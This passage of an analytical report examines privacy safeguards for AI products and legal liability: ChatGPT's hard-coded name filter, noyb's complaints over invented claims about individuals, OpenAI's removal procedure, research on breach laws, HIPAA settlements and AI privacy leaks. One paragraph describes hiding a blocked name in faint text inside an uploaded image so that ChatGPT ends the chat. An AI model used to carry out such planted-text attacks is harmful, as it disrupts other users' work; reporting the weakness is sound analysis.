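A filter on the false claim itself would be hard to write because no list could include every wording. ChatGPT could state that Hood "went to prison", "served time" or "was jailed over bribes". But almost every false answer about Hood contains his name, so a filter on "Brian Hood" catches nearly all of them. It also catches the true answers about him.

Suppose 1,000 answers a month mention Hood and 20 of them repeat the false bribery story, so an answer that contains his name has a 2% chance of being false. By the threshold rule used for masking, blocking all 1,000 is worthwhile if a false answer does at least 49 times as much harm as the loss of a correct one. The ratio is easily that high for a company that fears a lawsuit and loses almost nothing when an answer fails. It might also be that high for Hood and ChatGPT's users, because a false report of a prison sentence can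 ruin a career. For them, it would be far lower if the error were a wrong birthday.

OpenAI also had less restrictive options. It could have made ChatGPT decline questions about Hood's life but still write his name in a letter, or hidden one answer and let the chat continue. OpenAI told Zittrain that the filter was a patch from early 2023 and that it planned something more refined, but the patch was still running in December 2024. Because the filter covered so few names, OpenAI had little commercial reason to replace it.

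### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. It filed the first with Austria's regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and announced it in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

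ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for Schrems. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase it. OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. So Schrems apparently got no filter despite his formal request, while Zittrain got one without asking. The difference would make sense if ChatGPT had invented something much worse about Zittrain than a wrong date of birth, but OpenAI hasn't published what it found.

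The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. He asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it gave his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and retrain its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

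It is unclear how ChatGPT came to write this. *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case linked to Holmen's name. But it published only a screenshot, and Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, so his messages may have influenced the answer. That wouldn't excuse the accusation, but it would affect how likely a neighbour or employer was to get the same answer.

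OpenAI seems to have solved Holmen's immediate problem without a name filter. In an AFP report carried by Dawn (2025), noyb said that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after OpenAI gave it web search. noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system. The saved conversation does still contain it, but the model may not.

The law has not even settled whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, ChatGPT's answer about Holmen is almost certainly personal data, because it gave a full name, a town, a date and a prison sentence, and nothing in it looked fictional.

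If the GDPR does apply, the dispute depends on what counts as a "reasonable" step for a system that can't guarantee accurate answers. OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong, but noyb is right that a warning doesn't cancel a legal duty. Noyb also argues that a system which can't produce accurate results must not be used to generate data about individuals. Taken literally, that would require OpenAI to extend its name filter to everyone. A narrower duty to check claims about named people against sources and fix reported errors quickly would have helped Holmen without blocking anyone's name.

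Both complaints ended up in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. noyb had tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway, arguing that the Dublin office was mainly a sales office with no real power over the model. Jansen reported in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling that case. The commission passed the Austrian complaint to its complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending late that year, 19 months after noyb filed it.

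### Who paid for the filter

The filter blocked a name regardless of whose it was. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write the boy's school report without substituting another name. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who entered "David Mayer" as their own name in ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT then wouldn't acknowledge the name.

One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered from this kind of matching because a Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. Mayer's family told The New York Times that the mix-up disrupted his travel, froze his payments and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the filter.

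Blocking the names removed true information as well as false. ChatGPT could no longer falsely say that Hood had gone to prison, but it also couldn't say that he was a whistleblower. When Zittrain asked it who founded the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre he helped set up, it named two colleagues and left him out. Turley told The New York Times that it was "chilling" for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". Blocking the name of a mayor or regulator also makes it harder for citizens to find out what that person has done in office.

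The filter let strangers interrupt other people's work. For example, someone could hide "Jonathan Turley" in faint lettering in a photo of a contract. If a user uploaded the photo and asked for a summary, and ChatGPT copied the name into its answer, the chat would end. TechRound mentions a demonstration in which researchers embedded blocked names in images as hard-to-read text.

With so few names on the list, the total damage was probably small, but it would have grown quickly if OpenAI had treated every complaint this way, especially those from people with common names. Techdirt calls hard-coded names possibly the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but not a sustainable one. It would rather hold users responsible if they publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. That would work for a journalist who prints a false story, but it would not help someone like Holmen if an employer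 believes the chatbot's story and rejects his application, because the employer publishes nothing and Holmen never learns why.

### OpenAI's removal procedure in 2026

OpenAI now has a published procedure for these requests. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask it to keep inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the company then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers factors such as the person's role in public life, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, and its effect on the person, none of which decides the outcome alone.

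The table applies some of these factors to three of the earlier cases.

| | Hood | Schrems | Holmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public role | Mayor | Well-known campaigner | None |
| False information | Prison for bribery | Date of birth | Murder of two sons |
| Likely impact | Severe | Slight | Severe |
| Public interest in other information about him | Strong | Strong | Weak |

In all three cases, the best result would be to remove the false claim and keep the rest, which the old filter couldn't do. The new procedure covers "certain personal information", which sounds narrower than a whole name, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it removes that information. If it still blocks the name, even a careful decision about Hood could lead to the same error message as before.

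Weighing each case is still clearly better than using the old filter. OpenAI can refuse a politician who wants to hide a true conviction, and it has to consider readers' interests, which the filter did not account for. The procedure also gives people like Holmen a way to complain without threatening to sue or attracting press coverage.

OpenAI's removal process will work less well for people who don't know what ChatGPT is telling others. OpenAI asks for links to the chats where the information appeared, but a false accusation may appear only in a stranger's chat. Holmen found the one against him by asking ChatGPT about himself. Applicants must also prove their identity, for example with a passport, and provide evidence that the information is wrong, because OpenAI warns that it can't investigate disputed facts. Holmen could probably obtain an official record showing no convictions, but someone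 falsely accused of an affair would have no comparable document to send.

OpenAI also decides how much weight each factor gets. If it refuses a request, the person who made it can complain to a regulator, though the noyb cases suggest a long wait. A reader who loses information has no similar remedy and will rarely notice that anything is missing. The GDPR therefore puts more pressure on OpenAI to remove too much than too little, as it does with masking. The cost of reviewing requests and the wish to keep ChatGPT useful give it reasons to remove less, and nobody outside the company can tell which pressure is stronger.

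OpenAI's description of the procedure gives no numbers for requests, approvals or refusals. Google has since 2014 published such numbers for European requests to remove search results. Zittrain wants an independent record of how companies deliberately shape their chatbots' answers. He points to Lumen, a database at his research centre that records legal demands to remove material from Google Search. It doesn't yet cover privacy demands.

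A count of approved removals would not measure how much other information disappeared with each one. OpenAI could measure this by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after a removal, both about the person and about others with the same name. It could then publish the share of correct answers lost, without naming anyone.

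## What has been measured about privacy penalties and harm

Nobody has counted how many people any of the AI safeguards described so far has protected or harmed. Researchers have measured the effects of privacy law in older settings: identity theft after states made firms report data breaches, heart attack patients in hospitals that had suffered a breach, and apps and websites under the GDPR. All their data come from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

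### Breach notices and identity theft

By the end of 2009, 45 US states required firms to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. California's law came first and most of the others followed between 2005 and 2008, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%.

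The study used identity theft complaints to the FTC, totaled by state and half-year from 2002 to 2009. Its model compares the change in a state's complaints after its law took effect with the change elsewhere over the same period. The model controls for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

The estimated reduction grew as the work went on. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported 2% from an early version with data up to 2007, and a later draft put it at 5.7%. The direction stayed the same, but 6.1% is only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

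It is also unclear what the 6.1% is a percentage of. The FTC's complaints don't show which thefts began with a breach, so the model has to count all identity theft. In the draft, Romanosky and colleagues show that this still gives the right number of thefts avoided, provided the laws don't affect thefts with other causes, but the percentage reduction depends on which thefts are included in the total. If the laws cut all identity theft by 6.1%, and breaches caused 35% of it (the highest share Romanosky and colleagues cite), then thefts caused by breaches fell by about 17%.

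Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft didn't adopt breach notification laws earlier or pass them faster. They checked because a growing identity theft problem might have led states to pass laws sooner. A harder problem is that the laws could change how many thefts people report. Someone who gets a letter about a breach may check her credit record and discover a theft she would otherwise have missed. These extra reports would make the laws look less effective than they are.

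In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects to treating these laws as one policy because they differ in who must be told, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before a firm has to send a notice. He retests them with a newer method, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

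Even if the 6.1% is right, it doesn't measure the effect of penalties. The laws could work because firms improved security to avoid embarrassment and cost, or because people who got a breach notification letter froze their credit. The main model records only whether a state had a law, even though the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. Comparing states by the size of the penalty would come much closer to measuring the effect of liability.

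The result applies fairly well when an AI chatbot leaks card or account numbers, because a notified victim can cancel them. It applies poorly to a leaked conversation about an affair or a diagnosis, because a notice doesn't help much and the harm would never appear in the FTC's identity theft figures.

### Heart attack patients after a breach

Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann studied whether the security that hospitals add after a breach harms patients. Their 2019 paper, *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, compared hospitals that had reported a breach with other hospitals. It measured changes in how long patients waited for an electrocardiogram, the heart recording used to diagnose a heart attack, and in the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days.

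In the three years after a breach, the wait rose by as much as 2.7 minutes and the death rate among heart attack patients by as much as 0.36 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in TMLT's *Study shows increased cyber security can affect patient outcomes*. Alder quotes a range of 0.23 to 0.36 points for the death rate, which had been falling by about 0.4 points a year nationwide. In a hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year, that is one or two extra deaths a year.

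Choi and his co-authors suggest that new security steps slow doctors and nurses down. That is plausible, since longer logins and quicker automatic logouts delay them a little at every computer. But the study didn't observe which measures each hospital had added. A breach can also bring lawsuits, distracted managers and a hurried change of software, any of which might affect care. Care at hospitals that suffer breaches may also have been following a different trend before the breach.

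Another weakness of the death rates is that Medicare's published figures pool three years of patients, so a rate for the year after a breach includes many people treated before it. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), found a similar rise of about 0.34 points in the first year (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.6). It uses largely the same data, so it is hardly an independent replication.

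*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* applied a similar design to hospitals in California and found no significant fall in productivity. Both results can be true, because a hospital can treat as many patients as before while each waits slightly longer for a test. Login records would provide a better check of whether security caused the delays. If it did, the delays should be longest where staff had to log in most often.

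This study comes closest to measuring how an over-strict safeguard harms patients, though its evidence is suggestive rather than firm. It concerns lost time, whereas a filter that masks "Parkinson's" removes information. An AI assistant could make either problem smaller or larger. Still, the study gives hospitals good reason to measure delays as well as leaks when they tighten a control.

### Apps and trackers under the GDPR

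Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that half as many new apps entered the store in the quarters after it took effect in May 2018.

"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" also models which apps people choose and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. In the model, the GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run. Most apps that leave a store had few users, so the exits alone would do little damage. The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which of them would have become popular.

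A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control condition and lacks a key variable, so it probably overestimates the exits. The objection is serious because Google was also removing apps from its store for its own reasons in those years, and a comparison of dates can't separate the two causes. Apps available only outside Europe would have made a useful comparison group.

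The estimate that consumer surplus fell by a third also leaves out any benefit from better privacy, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. European apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Nobody has measured that gain and the loss of apps in the same units.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines how more than 27,000 popular websites used outside companies for advertising, traffic measurement and similar services. Many of these companies track visitors. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of such companies for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and the paper estimates that market concentration rose by 17% as a result.

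The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues found that the changes lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Of the results here, this one bears most directly on penalty exposure, because websites faced the same law for every type of supplier but the change persisted where a fine seemed most likely. But the result covers only one category over a few months, and advertising may have differed in other ways.

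The study's main limit is that it counts suppliers, not data or harm. If a website drops three small trackers and keeps Google's, a visitor's privacy may have changed very little. Something similar could happen with AI, because a hospital worried about liability has a reason to choose a large supplier with a ready contract, and that choice may have nothing to do with how well the supplier's filter works.

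### What the American health regulator penalises

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes its HIPAA settlements, so readers can compare what organisations paid with what happened to patients. The table covers nine settlements from 2026. In a settlement, the organisation pays without a final ruling that it broke the law.

| Organisation | Main failings HHS alleged | People affected | What is known of the harm | Paid | Per person |
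|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the World Ranch, addiction clinic | No proper risk analysis | 1,980 | Intruder got into an employee's email | $103,000 | $52 |
| MMG Fusion, software supplier | Disclosure; no proper risk analysis; didn't tell its customers | About 15 million | Patient data posted on the dark web | $10,000 | Under a tenth of a cent |
| Star Group's health plan | Disclosure; no proper risk analysis | 9,316 | Data stolen | $245,000 | $26 |
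| Axia Women's Health | No proper risk analysis | 37,989 | Data possibly stolen | $320,000 | $8.42 |
| Consociate, benefits administrator | No proper risk analysis | 136,539 | Intruder reached a server holding patient data | $225,000 | $1.65 |
| Assured Imaging | Disclosure; no proper risk analysis; late notices | 244,813 | Server infected with ransomware | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| OSF Healthcare | Disclosure; no proper risk analysis; late notices | 53,907 | Data stolen | $552,250 | $10 |
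| Azul Vision, eye clinics | Late access to records | 1 | Patient waited almost two years | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Lehigh Valley Health Network | Disclosure; no proper risk analysis; late notices | About 134,000 | Nude photos of patients published | $800,000 | $6 |

Penalties are only loosely related to the number of people affected. Assured Imaging's breach affected 124 times as many people as the addiction clinic's, but the company paid less than four times as much. MMG Fusion paid a fifth of what Azul Vision paid over one patient's late records. HHS says it considered MMG's finances. That is reasonable if the alternative was bankruptcy, but it means a small supplier holding data on millions of people has little reason to fear a fine.

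Larger companies have paid more for breaches of that size. HHS's *Resolution Agreements* lists one health insurer that paid $6.85 million over a breach affecting more than 10.4 million people and another that paid $5.1 million over one affecting more than 9.3 million. Both payments were still well under a dollar per person affected.

The sensitivity of the data doesn't explain the amounts either. The ransomware gang that attacked Lehigh Valley published clinical photographs of naked patients to force it to pay a ransom, yet the $800,000 penalty was less per person than OSF paid over prescriptions, account numbers and similar records. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, calls the penalty relatively light and wonders whether HHS held back because patients had already won money in court.

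All eight hacking cases involved a missing risk analysis, the written assessment of where patient data is and what could go wrong with it. In the fourteenth case of HHS's special initiative on risk analysis, the health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts paid $450,000 (LaMaster and Connelly, 2026). A hospital with a mediocre filter and a thorough risk analysis may therefore be in a better legal position than one with an excellent filter and no analysis. This isn't necessarily a bad rule, because an honest analysis would often find the weakness before an attacker did, and an auditor can check whether a hospital has done one, though HHS can't tell from the document alone whether patients are safer.

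HHS counts Azul Vision's case as the 55th action in another initiative, on patients' right to see their records. Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action* describes another of these actions, involving a man who asked the health company Concentra for his records six times. HIPAA has no penalty for over-strict masking, but it does punish withholding patients' records from them, and quite heavily for each person affected.

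Settlements are also rare and slow. HHS's list has 19 entries between January and mid-August 2025, while organisations report hundreds of large breaches a year. The 2026 hacking settlements came roughly three to six years after the breach or the report of it. For example, HHS settled with OSF in July 2026 over ransomware that OSF discovered in April 2021. A hospital will probably replace its AI assistant more than once in that time. If one large breach in 25 ended in a payment of $10 per person, the expected penalty would be 40 cents per person, paid several years later.

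Lawsuits can cost much more. Lehigh Valley agreed in 2024 to pay $65 million to settle a class action, 81 times what HHS obtained. *LVHN reaches $65 million settlement over patient data breach* gives the number of patients as 134,000, so the settlement averages about $485 each. The payments also matched the harm more closely. Insurance Journal's *Hospital to Pay $65M to End Suit Over Cyber Attack* reports payments of $50 to $70,000 per person, with the most for those whose nude photos were published. One extreme case doesn't show that lawsuits usually work this well, and patients' lawyers have little reason to sue over harm that nobody can trace.

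### Why a court cancelled MD Anderson's fine

In 2012 and 2013, MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, lost a laptop and two USB drives with unencrypted data on about 34,000 people, according to Midpage. HHS fined it $4,348,000. The hospital challenged the fine, and a federal appeals court cancelled all of it in January 2021. Judge Oldham wrote for the court in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* that the fine was "arbitrary, capricious, and contrary to law".

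The encryption rule required MD Anderson to have a mechanism for encrypting data. DisputeSoft notes that the hospital had several, and the court held that the rule didn't require them to work on every device. The court also read "disclosure" as deliberately releasing data to someone outside the organisation. Losing a USB drive isn't deliberate, and HHS hadn't proved that an outsider received the data.

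HHS had also treated similar cases differently, since it hadn't fined other organisations that lost unencrypted devices. Alston & Bird concludes that the agency must now consider what it did in comparable cases. Finally, HHS had misread the statutory cap on penalties. For violations with reasonable cause, the cap was $100,000 a year for each type of violation, but HHS had applied a cap of $1.5 million. It conceded during the case that it couldn't defend a penalty of more than $450,000.

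TeachPrivacy says the court makes some good points but parts of its opinion go too far. The requirement to prove that an outsider received the data seems to be one of the weaker parts. A hospital that leaves a USB drive on a bus will rarely learn who picked it up, but the patients are at risk either way.

The court's reading of "mechanism" matters most for AI safeguards. The encryption rule doesn't govern masking, but if courts read other security rules the same way, a hospital could satisfy them by having a filter, even one that misses many names. Hospitals would then have another reason to buy a filter without checking how well it works. HHS has since emphasized risk analysis, which partly avoids this problem because the risk analysis rule requires the analysis to be "accurate and thorough".

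### Five privacy failures of AI products

None of the nine settlements concerns an AI system. But many other privacy failures have involved AI, and they allow a rough test of whether the settings that compliance favours would have helped. These include masking, short retention, and keeping risky features off by default.

| Failure | What went wrong | Would a setting that compliance favours have prevented it? |
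|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT shared chats, July 2025 | Google listed chats that users had shared and marked as discoverable | No. The option was off until the user ticked a box |
| Grok shared chats, August 2025 | Search engines listed chats whose users had only pressed "share" | Probably, if xAI had kept shared pages out of search by default |
| McDonald's hiring chatbot, June 2025 | An old administrator account had the password "123456" | Not masking. Deleting old applications would have reduced the damage |
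| Bondu's AI toy, January 2026 | Anyone with a Google account could open children's chats | Short retention would have reduced the damage |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026 | The assistant summarised emails labelled confidential | No. The setting was on, and a bug bypassed it |

The two sharing cases differ in whether users chose to make their conversations discoverable. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. Their users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, but many evidently didn't understand what that meant, so asking for consent didn't prevent the exposure. OpenAI removed the option within days. Forbes found more than 370,000 Grok conversations, whose users had seen no such box. The GDPR requires default settings that keep personal data from becoming available to an unlimited number of people without the person's intervention. Most people press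 "share" to send a link to a friend, though xAI might argue that pressing it counts as an intervention. A default chosen to comply with the GDPR could therefore have prevented the Grok exposure.

The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could reach up to 64 million records of job applicants' chats with Olivia, the hiring assistant that Paradox.ai runs for McDonald's restaurants. Masking would have done little for the applicants, because a restaurant needs a name and a phone number to invite someone to an interview. The obvious remedies were setting a proper password and closing a test account that nobody had used since 2019. A thorough risk analysis would have found the account, which supports HHS's emphasis on risk analysis.

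Bondu makes a soft toy that talks with children, and its web portal exposed about 50,000 chat transcripts. Parents used the portal to read their own child's chats, which they could not have done if Bondu had deleted every chat immediately. Checking which family an account belonged to would have protected the children and kept the feature. As in the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, the fault was in ordinary software around the model.

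A bug in Copilot shows that a compliance setting doesn't guarantee protection. Organisations had labelled emails as confidential and set a policy to keep Copilot away from them, but the bug let it summarise messages in the drafts and sent folders. An auditor who checked only the configuration would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see, so the harm was probably small.

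These five cases can't show how often the settings work, because when a filter masks a name and an attacker later steals the text, there may be no story to report. They also don't show how much people suffered. The reports give the number of chats or records exposed, and in most cases nobody knows whether a stranger used them. The cases do suggest that a company that spent its whole privacy budget on masking and consent boxes would leave some of the largest exposures open.

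### The missing dataset

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the chain from penalty to harm, and nobody has combined safeguard settings, penalties and harm in one dataset. Romanosky and colleagues had data on laws and identity theft but not on what firms changed. Choi and his co-authors studied breaches and deaths without a record of the security measures. HHS has records of violations and payments, and companies such as OpenAI and the customers of LiteLLM have the data on safeguard settings.

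A study of how privacy liability shapes AI safeguards could start with a few hundred hospitals that use an AI assistant. Each hospital would supply a monthly copy of its safeguard settings. Researchers would add records of each hospital's fines, lawsuits and insurance terms.

The MD Anderson ruling could be used to test whether penalties change filter settings. It binds courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and a hospital can challenge a HIPAA penalty in the appeals court for its own region. A hospital in northern Texas therefore has a stronger defence than a similar one across the border in Oklahoma. If the Texan hospitals had looser filters, but hospital chains that use one configuration in both states showed no difference, liability would be a likely cause. However, the difference in expected penalties may be too small to matter, because HHS has lowered its yearly caps everywhere.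 In that case, a better test would compare states whose courts differ in how easily patients can sue after a breach.

Some hospitals could test whether the filter's threshold affects harm by randomly assigning two reasonable thresholds to different weeks or wards. Clinicians who didn't know which threshold was used would review a sample of answers for errors that could affect care. If 2% of answers had such an error with the looser filter and 3% with the stricter one, the study would need about 3,800 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the answers were independent. It would actually need somewhat more, because answers to the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

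Leaks are much harder to study this way. If one note in 100,000 led to a harmful exposure and the stricter filter halved that rate, the study would need about 4.7 million notes in each group. Researchers could instead add invented patients to the notes and count how many of the invented names reached the supplier. That would measure exposure. Finding out how often exposure leads to lost money, lost work or distress would require a separate survey of people whose data had leaked.

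Hospitals may not want to take part in the study, because a record showing that they knew their filter missed names could help a patient's lawyer. Fear of liability, which the study would measure, could therefore prevent the study from happening. HHS could reduce this fear by promising not to use the data in enforcement, but it can't promise that patients won't use it in lawsuits.

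## What this implies for using liability to make AI safer

Governments can control a risky product by setting rules before anyone gets hurt, or by making whoever causes harm pay afterwards. Privacy law does both. A HIPAA fine punishes breaking a rule, whether or not a patient was harmed. The Lehigh Valley class action paid the most to the patients the breach hurt most. Economists have studied when each approach makes companies careful and when it makes them careful about the wrong things.

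### When paying for harm works

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works best when a company knows more about the risk than any official, can pay for the harm it causes, and can be identified by its victims.

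A hospital knows its own notes better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a patient whose care plan went wrong because a filter masked "Parkinson's" would have to discover the masking, prove that it caused the error and find a lawyer willing to take the case. Even a patient whose data leaked may find that the company can't pay. Running the liability system also costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive, according to estimates cited in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008).

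The table applies these questions to the earlier cases.

| Case | Who loses if the setting is too strict | Can they tell? | What the law or standard specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing patient identifiers | Patients whose notes lose medical facts | Rarely | Eighteen kinds of identifier |
| AI features in hospitals | Staff and patients | Staff can, patients usually can't | A contract with the supplier |
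| Deleting prompts | Victims of misuse that nobody detected | Almost never | Secure storage and, in Europe, a limit based on purpose |
| Card security codes | Almost nobody | Not applicable | One item of data |
| Training on Europeans' chats | Users who wait for a product | Yes | A legal basis, notices and a way to object |
| Names ChatGPT wouldn't write | Readers and people with the same name | Yes, because the chat stopped | Accurate data |

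The cases only partly support the idea that laws work better when they specify results rather than types of data. The card rule specifies a type of data, the security code, and works well because a thief needs the code and hardly anyone else does once the payment has gone through. The GDPR's accuracy duty specifies a result, but a company can avoid making false statements about someone by making no statements about them at all.

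### Too much care and too little

Many privacy rules ask for "reasonable" or "appropriate" protection, so a hospital must choose its filter before it knows what a court or regulator will accept. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little, even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

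In their model, x is the amount of risk a firm takes, B(x) is the firm's benefit from taking it, L(x) is the expected harm to others and F(x) is the probability that a court finds the firm liable. If a liable firm pays for all the harm, its expected gain is

B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Taking less risk reduces the harm, L, but the firm saves only part of that reduction because it might never have to pay. Taking less risk also lowers F, which saves the firm money without sparing anyone else any harm. If the saving from a lower F is large enough, the firm takes too much care. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the balance depends on

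[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where the primes mean rates of change. A positive result means that the firm has a reason to take more risk than is best for society, and a negative result means that it has a reason to take less.

Suppose leaks from a hospital's AI would cause expected harm of 100 with a looser filter and 90 with a stricter one. The stricter filter would also make the AI's answers worse, which would cost the hospital 15, so society is better off with the looser filter. The hospital doesn't know how much expected harm a court would accept. The limit might be 80 (a 40% chance), 95 (20%) or 110 (40%), so the hospital has a 60% chance of being liable with the looser filter and a 40% chance with the stricter one.

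| What a liable hospital pays | Average payment, looser filter | Average payment, stricter filter | Saving from the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| All the harm, divided by 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the harm above what the court accepts | 9 | 4 | 5 |

If the hospital must pay for all the harm, it spends 15 on the stricter filter to save 24, although the filter prevents only 10 of harm. The second row shows a standard remedy when firms often escape liability. If a firm pays only 60% of the time, a court divides the damages by 0.6 to make up for the times it doesn't pay. Here that makes the problem worse, because the hospital would spend up to 40 to prevent 10 of harm. To reduce the hospital's saving to 10, the court would have to cut damages to about 42% of the harm.

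The last row shows the opposite problem. The hospital would refuse a stricter filter that cost 7, even though the filter would prevent 10 of harm. As with the threshold rule, weak enforcement leads to too little care.

The result also changes if patients bear part of the cost of worse answers. If they bore 12 of the 15, the hospital would choose the stricter filter even under the last rule, because the filter would cost it 3 and save it 5.

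The theory also helps explain why hospitals like Safe Harbor's fixed list of identifiers, which reduces legal uncertainty. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises research that found such uncertainty hurts firms when larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement.

### Work that nobody counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores as its main example. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In the paper's model, an employer may do better to pay a flat wage. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the less an employer should reward the parts that compete with it for the worker's time.

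Suppose a hospital's filter team has 100 hours a month. An hour spent looking for missed names lowers the hospital's expected penalty, but an hour spent checking whether the filter has wrongly removed diagnoses doesn't. A larger fine for leaks would shift more hours from diagnoses to names. Taken literally, the model implies that a regulator should keep fines for leaks modest until it can measure over-blocking. But modest fines work only if an organization would put reasonable effort into its filter without a stronger incentive. That is plausible for a hospital whose staff care about patients, and less so for a company that makes money from collecting data.

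Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Security staff could count missed names while clinicians checked for lost medical facts. But the same threshold affects both results, so the hospital would still have to decide whose advice to follow when they disagreed.

Scholars have described a similar problem inside companies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that personnel departments at American employers responded to laws against discrimination by creating policies and training courses that did little for equality, and that courts then accepted these as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that the same thing is happening with privacy.

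The GDPR requires companies to assess risks to the people whose data they hold. Waldman's most relevant finding is that privacy professionals often treat this as a way to reduce risks to the company. A former law firm lawyer told Waldman he had seen many privacy programmes based on the risk of fines, lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation. Waldman concedes that a possible fine of 4% of turnover gets executives to take privacy seriously.

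Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* reached a more hopeful conclusion nine years earlier. They interviewed chief privacy officers and found a growing emphasis on preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations, rather than just on notices and consent forms. They attributed this shift to the FTC, privacy advocates, the press, market pressure and the privacy officers themselves.

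The two studies differ partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose people whom other privacy officers considered leaders, so they probably saw the best practices. Waldman spoke to a small group at two industry conferences, though he also studied trade literature and compliance products. Neither study measured whether people's data was safer.

Bamberger and Mulligan want regulators to keep the flexibility that vague law gives them, because it lets them respond to new practices. Waldman argues that companies use the same vagueness to decide for themselves what the law means. The cases here suggest that vague law works better when a regulator examines the product. Ireland's regulator used the GDPR's broad principles to get several companies to drop plans to train on private messages. By contrast, MD Anderson escaped its fine partly because a court read the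 encryption rule loosely.

### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give mainly to avoid being sued, such as an unnecessary scan. It can also mean avoiding a risky operation that might help the patient, which is closer to a hospital's decision to disable a useful AI feature. In both settings, whoever fears liability makes the choice, and someone else bears many of the consequences.

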